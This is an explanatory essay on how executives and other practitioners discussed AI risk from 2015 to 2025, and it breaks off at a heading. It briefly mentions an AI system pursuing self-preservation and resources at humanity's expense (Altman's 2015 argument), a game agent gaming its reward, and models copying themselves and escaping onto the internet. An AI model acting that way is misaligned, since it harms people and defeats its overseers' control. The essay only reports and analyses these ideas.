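# How practitioner commentary on AI risk shifted between 2015 and 2025

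## Who are the practitioners, and how can their views be compared over ten years?

Between 2015 and 2025, company executives, lawyers, doctors, engineers and military officers wrote and spoke about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), as did the scientists who study it. Some warned of catastrophe, including human extinction. Others talked about harm that had already begun, such as biased software, fraud and lost jobs. Whether the balance between these concerns appears to have shifted over the decade depends partly on whom one counts as a practitioner and which records one reads.

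A few dates help with orientation:

- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an open letter on research priorities for AI.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found the AI company OpenAI.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
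- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- November 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- June 2024: the European Union adopts its AI Act.
- February 2025: governments and companies meet at the Paris AI summit.

### Who counts

A practitioner is a professional who builds, sells, buys, insures, regulates or works alongside AI but does not research it for a living. A radiologist who reads scans with AI software and an underwriter who prices insurance against chatbot errors are both practitioners, but a professor of machine learning is not.

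Some of the best-known figures are harder to classify than others. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, fit the definition easily because they are executives without research careers in AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, took a doctorate in neuroscience and published research before he ran a laboratory. Dario Amodei trained in biophysics and led research at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Both men now run companies, so they count as practitioners, but their opinions may not be typical of executives. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, falls outside the group because he spent his decade at Google as a researcher. His warnings may well have influenced practitioners, but they are not evidence of what practitioners thought.

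The rule classifies people by the job they hold when they speak. Amodei was a working researcher in 2016 and a chief executive from 2021, so concerns he had held for years entered the practitioner record in 2021 as if they were new.

Other writers define practitioners differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with what it calls AI practitioners, a group that includes managers, data scientists, software engineers, researchers (16 per cent of the participants) and a professor. Its findings need to be sorted by occupation before they are useful for the present question.

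### Words for risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, through misuse or loss of human control. For example, a group with little training might use an AI model to help it make and release a dangerous pathogen. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written for governments with guidance from over 100 experts.

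Existential risk is catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The standard AI example is a system that people can no longer correct or switch off, and that takes power and eventually destroys humanity. A pathogen that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

Near-term risk is harm from AI that is already happening or that people expect soon, such as bias, misinformation, job loss or breaches of privacy. For example, a criminal might clone a relative's voice to extract money from a pensioner. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common these crimes are remains limited.

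Speakers do not keep to these definitions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that even specialists switch between the terms, citing an article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in which "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" appear to be synonyms. The paper proposes that existential risk should primarily mean extinction. That would make counting easier, but it gives less weight to a future in which people survive under permanent subjection, which some speakers have in mind.

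The boundary between near-term and catastrophic risk is blurred for a different reason. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate at least four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. These don't always go together. An algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations, which makes the technology near-term and the effect long-term. Such confusion has disrupted actual debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the existential threat from superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the argument he was attacking, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did not depend on its arriving soon.

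AI-assisted cyberattacks can fall into more than one risk category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists cyberattack and fraud among the risks with strong evidence and substantial actual harm, which makes them near-term. It also describes international initiatives that put cyberattacks among the "red lines" for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), next to self-replication and help with making weapons. Both classifications are reasonable, because an attack that empties one firm's bank account may use similar tools to one that shuts down a country's power and water for a month, but only the second approaches a catastrophe. So when an executive says "AI cyberattacks worry me", the category depends on the size of the harm the speaker describes.

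The same statement can also belong in different categories ten years apart. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) predicts that many effects labelled near-term, in surveillance, job automation and military capabilities, will grow more disruptive as AI improves. Concerns can move in the other direction too. A warning that criminals would use AI to break into networks was speculation in 2015, but by 2025 it described real events.

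### Framing and agenda-setting

Two ideas from mass communication research explain how such warnings might influence their audience. Framing means presenting an issue so that some problems, causes and remedies stand out over others. In the usual academic account, given in Entman's *Framing* (1993), this can involve defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a treatment, though not necessarily all four.

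His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that same option, only 22 per cent chose it.

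For AI, the choice of frame mostly affects the remedy. Suppose a model can write working attack code. A speaker who presents this as an early sign of machines beyond human control will probably ask for limits on frontier AI. If the speaker presents the model as a tool for thieves, better bank security or stiffer liability seems the natural remedy. Frames also lose parts as people repeat them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a call for strict regulation because superintelligence is coming may be shortened to the claim that it is coming, which excites investors. They consider this mechanism plausible but did not measure it.

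Elite framing is framing by people with unusual access to media or government, such as chief executives and senior officials. Their access is a reason to question their motives, since an executive who asks for regulation may be hoping for rules that suit the company. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests.

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, gain the attention of the public or lawmakers. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". For example, a month of front-page warnings about extinction from AI might lead voters to name AI as an important problem without making them any less doubtful that extinction is likely.

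McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the emphasis in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The correlation between voters' priorities and major news items was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove the effect. Editors could have been following their readers, and a match between two group averages cannot show that any one voter took a priority from the news. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount how later researchers moved from the prominence of an issue to the prominence of its attributes, which brings agenda-setting close to framing. For AI, that means asking which danger people associate with the technology, as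 well as whether they think about it at all.

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk reduces concern about near-term risk, because attention may be limited. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count against it. It also matters which lawmakers turn their attention to AI. In the United States, federal law can override state law (preemption), so if one concern dominates in Congress, Congress can undo what a state legislature has done about another.

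### Four kinds of evidence

Public statements, such as speeches, interviews, testimony and social media posts, are the richest source, but also the easiest to misuse through selective quotation. For example, the head of a software firm might give an hour's interview, mostly about customer fraud, and answer one question about extinction. If the newspaper builds its headline on that answer, anyone who later searches the archive will find an extinction warning. A transcript is a better source where one exists, but Entman warns against simply adding up positive and negative remarks, since that counts a passing aside and the central argument of a speech equally.

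Op-eds, which are signed opinion articles by people outside a newspaper's staff, give the writer's argument at length and in the writer's own words, but editors introduce bias by choosing which ones to print. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper used only about 15 per cent of the material available to it on a given day. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of Swedish op-eds, that editorial gatekeeping favours academics. With open letters, the selection happens earlier, when the organisers fix the wording and decide whom to approach. A signature shows that someone accepted the text, but not how they would themselves rank extinction against fraud or job loss.

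Unlike statements and op-eds, surveys put the same question to many people, but their samples may not be representative. Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees from people attending LinkedIn events on AI. Of these, 77 per cent were men and half lived in the United States, and the researchers thought the group was more experienced and better networked than the average practitioner. Yale's 2023 survey of chief executives may not be representative either, because it was taken at the university's own summit. Question wording also affects the answers. Entman cites survey research from the AIDS epidemic in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Similarly, more people would probably agree that government should "prevent AI from threatening humanity" than that it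 should "restrict new AI products", so comparing a survey that used the first wording with one that used the second would not show whether views had changed.

Company filings are easier to compare over time than interviews, but less candid. US public companies must submit a Form 10-K to the Securities and Exchange Commission every year, with a section on the most significant risks to the business or its securities. The format stays the same from year to year, and nearly every large listed firm files one. But lawyers shape the text. Companies have a reason to mention risks, because an incomplete or false filing can lead to enforcement, lawsuits or even criminal charges. But a frank admission about their own product can be used against them in court, so vague wording is safer. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found that boilerplate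 was common and that big technology firms often attributed wider social harms to misuse by third parties. When they read the AI passages of 50 companies closely, they found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities or of workers displaced by AI. This omission is little evidence of what the executives believed, because companies have to disclose risks to themselves and their investors, but not harm to everyone else.

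### When the speakers change and their minds do not

All four kinds of evidence share a problem that better quotation or sampling will not fix. Suppose a newspaper quotes ten practitioners on AI in 2016. Two head AI companies and stress catastrophe, while eight manage hospitals and stress near-term harm such as faulty diagnoses. In 2023 the newspaper again quotes ten practitioners, and the share stressing catastrophe has tripled. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

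| | 2016 | 2023, different mix of speakers | 2023, same ten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies quoted | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Of these, stressing catastrophe | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Hospital managers quoted | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Of these, stressing catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Overall share stressing catastrophe | 20% | 60% | 60% |

The headline figure is the same in the middle and last columns. The middle column shows a change of composition, because reporters called more company heads and fewer hospital managers, but nobody changed their mind. The last column shows a change of belief among four hospital managers.

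With figures for each group, we can separate the change due to composition from the change due to views shifting within groups. The composition part is the change in each group's share of the speakers times its average rate of stressing catastrophe over the two years, summed across groups. The views part is each group's average share of the speakers times the change in its rate, also summed across groups. In the middle column, company heads rise from 0.2 to 0.6 of the speakers at a constant rate of 1, so composition accounts for the whole increase of 40 percentage points (0.4 × 1). In the last column, managers stay at 0.8 of the speakers while their rate rises from 0 to 0.5, so changed views account for the whole 40-point increase (0.8 × 0.5).

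In practice, a population's attitudes usually shift both because individuals change their minds and because the population turns over. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, separated these two effects in US attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, but population turnover pushed steadily in one direction, while the effect of individuals changing their minds was erratic from survey to survey.

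Comparing groups over time can't show whether individuals changed their minds, since a cautious hospital manager may have replaced a less cautious one. Only following the same people can show that, and few studies of AI opinion do. Anthis and colleagues conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, but only 13 people took part both times, so an overall difference between the two years could reflect changed views, different participants, or both. One repeat participant, whom they call Simon, sells AI customer-service tools. In 2021 he thought that nobody had full accountability for such systems, because people keep building on top of earlier work. In 2023 he said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have given compatible answers to slightly different questions.

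The scope of a document can also change between editions. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those subjects to other assessments. Anyone who counted mentions of bias in the two editions could mistake this change in scope for a collapse in concern.

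## What did technology executives say about AI risk from 2015 to 2022?

In 2014 and 2015 the best-known executives who warned about AI were mostly talking about the end of humanity. By 2022 the large technology companies had published principles on bias, privacy and surveillance that barely mentioned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Most of the people behind these principles had not given the earlier warnings, so the change in subject is weak evidence that anyone had stopped worrying about the end of humanity.

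### Musk, Gates and Altman sound the alarm

Elon Musk began warning about AI in 2014, telling CNBC in June that he wanted to keep an eye on it because there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there". On 2 August he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he took an audience question about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes his guess that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and reports that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," and said that in such stories the man with the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. The comparison suggests that developers are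 overconfident, but it doesn't explain how a machine would escape their control.

In January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reprints his reply, in which he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs first, which should be positive if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

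Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, made a much fuller argument in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published on 25 February 2015, before OpenAI existed. The post opens by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but ranked it lower because it was less likely to kill everyone.

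Altman argued that developers usually give a program something to optimise, and that programs often find ways of optimising it that nobody predicted. He added that most goals, pursued far enough, could use resources that people now use, and that staying in existence helps with many goals. A machine could therefore destroy humans without hating them, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Altman thought such a machine was probably still some way off, but that self-improving software might advance slowly and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" that many people agreed the machine would be dangerous but felt safe because they thought it was distant or impossible.

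In the first week of March he followed this with *Machine intelligence, part 2*, where he asked the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests by its title that such requests were already familiar. Altman's was unusually specific:

- Regulators should look for groups developing superhuman AI, and companies should periodically show them what their systems can do, without disclosing how.
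- Beyond a certain checkpoint, the law could require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, approve each round of self-improvement by hand and let outsiders review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman system should have operating rules that forbid harm to humanity and allow it to detect rival systems but otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Governments should fund groups that comply, especially those doing safety research.
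- There should be a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

Altman doubted that the development safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, and conceded that nobody knew how to give a machine those operating rules. He also wanted "minimal drag on innovation", and did not expect a little regulation to make US companies lose their lead. At the end he thanked the people who had read drafts, especially Dario Amodei, then a researcher. The two were therefore exchanging ideas about superhuman AI years before Altman ran OpenAI and Amodei ran its rival Anthropic.

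In *The Software Revolution*, an earlier post on the same blog, Altman also predicted that software would "create wealth but destroy jobs", and that drastic inequality would be among the biggest social problems of the next 20 years. His concern about both extinction and economic harm is one small piece of evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least as it applies to speakers, though his readers may have remembered only one of the two.

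Altman's most quoted line dates from early June 2015. In an on-stage interview at Airbnb's Open Air conference, he said AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that until then "there'll be great companies". *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) printed this in a list of his choicest remarks, without the surrounding conversation, so the tone is hard to judge. It was more likely gallows humour than indifference, though it sounds indifferent on its own. In the next item on the list, Altman says that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and he had just invested in a company doing such research.

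In a seldom-quoted part of that interview, Altman was asked why people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one. He replied that they are "more sensitive to theatrical extreme risk" than to the slow and boring kind. Those who think extinction warnings distract from present harms make much the same complaint about AI.

### What the open letter asked for

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, was far milder than these statements, although Musk signed it. It recommended more research on making capable AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It referred only to "potential pitfalls" and gave more space to benefits, such as the possible eradication of disease and poverty. It did not mention extinction or ask for a pause, a ban or a law.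 An accompanying document listed research topics, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, the economic effects of automation and the possible loss of control over a superintelligence.

This wording let people who disagreed about superintelligence sign the same text, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated it, wanted that common ground. The executives who signed included Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the three founders of DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, though two months earlier he had spent an evening trying to persuade Musk that his fears were misplaced. Counting every signer as worried about extinction would greatly exaggerate how common that worry was.

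The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. In December he and Altman helped found OpenAI. Its explicit goal, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. Both men feared the technology, but they evidently did not believe that nobody should build it.

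### The case against worrying

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, had heard Musk's case in private before most of these statements. On 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun and several colleagues. The journalist Garrison Lovely reproduces an account of the dinner from a later book by Metz in his collection of executives' statements on existential risk. The Facebook side argued that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence. They said DeepMind's systems could collect points in games like Pong but were useless elsewhere, and that anyone could shut them down as easily as a car. Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it might pass from harmless to dangerous before anyone realised. Neither argument refuted the other, because the Facebook side was describing what AI could do in 2014 while Musk was describing how fast it was changing.

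Zuckerberg gave his public answer in 2016, in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. As Lovely recounts it, Döpfner asked whether fear of an AI takeover was "valid" or "hysterical", and Zuckerberg replied "more hysterical". He was thus choosing between two words that Döpfner had offered. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* reported simply that he had called Musk's warnings "hysterical", which makes the answer sound like an unprompted insult.

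Mark Zuckerberg gave three reasons for being relaxed about AI. First, he said machines serve humans by default and would continue to "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he added that chess computers are good at chess because people designed them to be, not because they taught themselves. Second, he argued that delaying AI would harm people, since self-driving cars would prevent road deaths and AI would help doctors diagnose disease. Third, he thought safety could come later. He compared people who worry about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said "people developed planes first and then took care of flight safety", and that nobody would ever have built a plane if safety had come first.

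At the Mobile World Congress that year, Zuckerberg said that most AI in use relied on recognising patterns in faces or voices, and that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works" (TechRadar, *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, 2016). Altman had drawn a different conclusion from the same lack of understanding, writing that we could be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

The aeroplane analogy works if early AI accidents resemble plane crashes, which kill a limited number of people and teach engineers what to fix. Altman argued that a self-improving machine might leave no survivors to learn anything. His observation about unpredicted solutions also weakens the claim that machines serve us by default. Metz describes a system that OpenAI trained to win points in a boat-racing video game. It won them by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. The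 designers had wanted a good racer, and nobody had dramatically "messed up". But the system could do nothing outside its game, which was the point Facebook's researchers had made over dinner.

Jeff Bezos, the chief executive of Amazon, joined the sceptics on 20 April 2018 at the Bush Center's Forum on Leadership in Texas. Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk* quotes him as saying that the idea of an "AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped. If people did build a system that could set its own agenda, he thought it unlikely that its "first instincts would be to exterminate us" and more likely that it would help. He also said that existing technology could only produce narrow AI for specific tasks.

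This is a good reply to the films in which machines turn on their makers. It is a weaker reply to Altman, who described a machine that has no such instinct and kills people because they are in the way. But PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos* reports that Bezos found autonomous weapons "extremely scary" and wanted an international treaty on the model of the Geneva Conventions. He dismissed loss of control but took seriously a kind of misuse that could also become catastrophic. He worried little about job losses, saying that farmers in 1918 would not have believed that anyone could make a living as a dog psychiatrist.

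Bezos also ran a company that already depended on AI. A year earlier, in a World Economic Forum (2017) article with a headline about "a golden age of AI", he had listed improved search results, product recommendations and stock forecasting among the uses of AI. Executives who used AI every day for forecasting may have found it harder than Musk did to imagine an AI overlord.

### Musk, the governors and the quarrel with Zuckerberg

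On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to US state governors at their summer meeting in Rhode Island. According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk expected a lot of job disruption, starting with transport, which he put at about 12 per cent of jobs. He also called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said he kept "sounding the alarm bell".

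In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk gives two arguments for acting early. The first is that regulation normally arrives only after a series of bad events, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. The second is that society could tolerate that delay with car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harmed some people but not society as a whole, whereas with AI, regulating after the harm would be too late. Musk may not have had Zuckerberg's airplane example in mind, but this is the most direct answer to it that any executive gave in these years.

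Musk also argued that a company that declines to build AI while its rivals go ahead will lose to them, and that its shareholders will ask why it is not moving faster. He said only a regulator can make every team "pause and make sure this is safe". By then he was asking for more than the 2015 letter had, and for something close to the pause demanded in a 2023 letter.

*Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), an NPR report published by WNCW, mentions that some governors were sceptical about regulating a technology still in development. Musk answered that government should begin by gaining "insight" into current research, and that awareness would make people "extremely afraid". NPR's reporter also noted that some critics suspected Musk of using his warnings to improve his brand.

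Eight days later, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's remarks during a live video. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and thought it "pretty irresponsible". He added that people should be careful about what they build and how others will use it (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited".

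Zuckerberg and Musk disagreed less than the headlines implied. Zuckerberg was optimistic about the quality of life "in the next five to 10 years" (Axios, 2017), while Musk gave the governors no date. Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction between how advanced AI is and how soon its effects will come fits this exchange well, since AI could save drivers' lives in 2025 and still destroy civilisation in 2060. The two men did disagree about what to do in the meantime. Zuckerberg feared that panic would delay the benefits, while Musk feared that governments would wait for a disaster before acting.

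Musk could also argue like Zuckerberg when his own products were at stake. Metz recalls that in 2018, after two fatal crashes involving Tesla's self-driving technology, Musk scolded reporters for neglecting the deaths that such technology could prevent. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought both men's views were extreme. He told Metz that the threat had not yet arrived, but that people should use the quiet years to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come".

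### Google and Microsoft turn to present harms

In 2018 the industry faced scrutiny over products it was already selling. That April, Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress for two days about Facebook's handling of private data and its part in spreading misinformation before the 2016 election. He said that many existing AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

Google's executives faced pressure from their own employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company was developing AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, which was worth only $9 million. Dozens later resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). The executives said they would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, chief executive Sundar Pichai published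 a set of AI principles.

Pichai set seven objectives for AI, which Digital Trends reproduces. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other principles. He also ruled out weapons, surveillance that "violates accepted norms", other technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses contrary to international law and human rights. Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to the agency report in SpaceWar, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

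These commitments closely match the staff's objections. The ban on weapons was concrete, but the promise on surveillance depended on whose norms counted as accepted. Pichai did not mention superintelligence or extinction. The pledge to build and test AI for safety might cover a system that escapes control, but it applies just as well to a faulty medical program. Pichai was promising that Google would regulate itself, and he did not ask for legislation.

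Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a lawyer, called for legislation in *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a blog post of 13 July. He wanted the government to regulate the technology with advice from a bipartisan commission of experts, and thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. He argued that software able to identify people from a photograph or camera raised questions of fundamental human rights, and asked readers to imagine a government tracking everywhere they had walked in the past month. He also worried that police might rely on "flawed or biased technological approaches" when deciding whom to investigate or arrest, a passage quoted in Fox News' *Microsoft calls for facial recognition technology rules given 'potential for abuse'* (2018).

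In December he added that he wanted a law that would let independent groups such as Consumer Reports test facial recognition for accuracy and unfair bias. He also gave a commercial reason for such a law, saying that the only protection against a "race to the bottom" was "a floor of responsibility that supports healthy market competition" (quoted in a press report reposted on Strategic Study India, 2018).

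Musk had made almost the same argument to the governors the year before. Both executives held that a careful company loses business to a careless one, and that only rules that bind every company can prevent this. Smith applied the argument to facial recognition rather than to the survival of civilisation, which made his version much easier to turn into a bill, because a legislator could specify the product, the test and the people harmed. His version also suited a company that wanted to keep selling the technology under rules it could meet.

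Pichai came to support legislation in a January 2020 op-ed for the *Financial Times*, *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*. He named two risks, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and abusive uses of facial recognition, and asked for proportionate rules that would weigh harms against benefits. He argued that existing law on privacy and medical devices could serve as a starting point, that self-driving cars would need new rules, and that governments should agree on common standards. He again did not mention extinction or loss of control. Pichai was asking governments to extend ordinary product regulation, not to create a new agency for an unprecedented danger, as Altman's 2015 list had.

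OpenAI's charter of April 2018 differs from other company documents of the period. In it, OpenAI committed itself to making highly autonomous systems safe. It worried that late-stage development could become a race without time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building such systems before it did. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with few products to sell.

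### Why ethics and bias became the usual corporate language

By 2018, companies were facing complaints about AI from people they could not ignore. Google's critics included its own engineers, who were expensive to replace, while Facebook faced members of Congress and European politicians. Early that year, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs, including one from Microsoft, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. None of these critics was asking about superintelligence, so a principle about it would not have satisfied them.

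European law also pushed companies to work on privacy and bias. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would place its strictest duties on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A company that wanted to sell in Europe had to document how it handled personal data and could expect a similar requirement for bias. It needed staff and procedures for this, and "responsible AI" was a convenient name for their work. No regulator required comparable work on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

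Executives also had less to lose by discussing bias than by discussing extinction. A company can test a product for bias, publish the result, correct the software and go on selling it. If Pichai or Smith had announced that advanced AI might kill everyone, people would have asked why their companies were developing it. Embarrassment probably mattered too. In 2018, at an exclusive conference that Amazon and Bezos organised, Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, still called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

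The record contains little sign that executives changed their minds. Musk, Altman and Gates had mostly spoken for themselves, on stage or online, and Altman and Gates were not running large AI businesses at the time. The later texts, Pichai's principles and Smith's post, carried the authority of Google and Microsoft, and lawyers and communications staff would normally check such documents. Neither text retracted an earlier warning about extinction. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from a change in who was speaking rather than in what executives believed.

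Interest in catastrophic risk also persisted elsewhere. The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger published an anxious essay on AI in June 2018. The same month Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, told Metz that one could now discuss the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". DeepMind and OpenAI had research groups working on AI safety by then, four years before ChatGPT was released and five years before Altman and other company heads signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

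## Why did executives warn of extinction in 2023, and what did they say afterwards?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Eighteen months later OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei were mostly talking about benefits, but by September 2026 both were backing a slower pace of development. The heads of the largest technology companies mostly played down the danger in 2023, and two of them, Zuckerberg and Huang, still opposed a slowdown in 2026.

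### The March letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. They thought that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". They did not use the word "extinction", but their examples included both near-term risks (propaganda and the automation of jobs) and catastrophic ones (nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation).

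The open letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

Musk and Wozniak signed, as they had in 2015. Fortune (2023) also lists Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator; Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture; and Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures within days and eventually more than 30,000. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies were best placed to train a model stronger than GPT-4, did not sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where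 we need the pause", and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to the timing, though made in hindsight, and it does not answer the signers' other demand, for outside audits. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in the summer of 2023.

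### Altman before the Senate

In January 2023 Altman told the podcast StrictlyVC that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, it can go "quite wrong". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes both remarks as examples of his candour, but the second is much vaguer than the first.

Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist on the same panel, then told the senators he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry might cause significant harm to the world but, as Lovely points out, did not mention extinction.

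He was less cautious in proposing a remedy than in describing the danger. He wanted a new agency that would license AI development above some level of capability and could revoke licences. Developers would have to test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and submit to independent audits. Much of this resembled his 2015 list. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, much as Pichai had in 2020.

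Altman meant the licences for future systems. In a conversation that the software firm Humanloop summarised that month, he said that existing models were not dangerous and that regulating or banning them would be a big mistake. Humanloop later took the summary down at OpenAI's request, according to Lovely.

### One sentence on extinction

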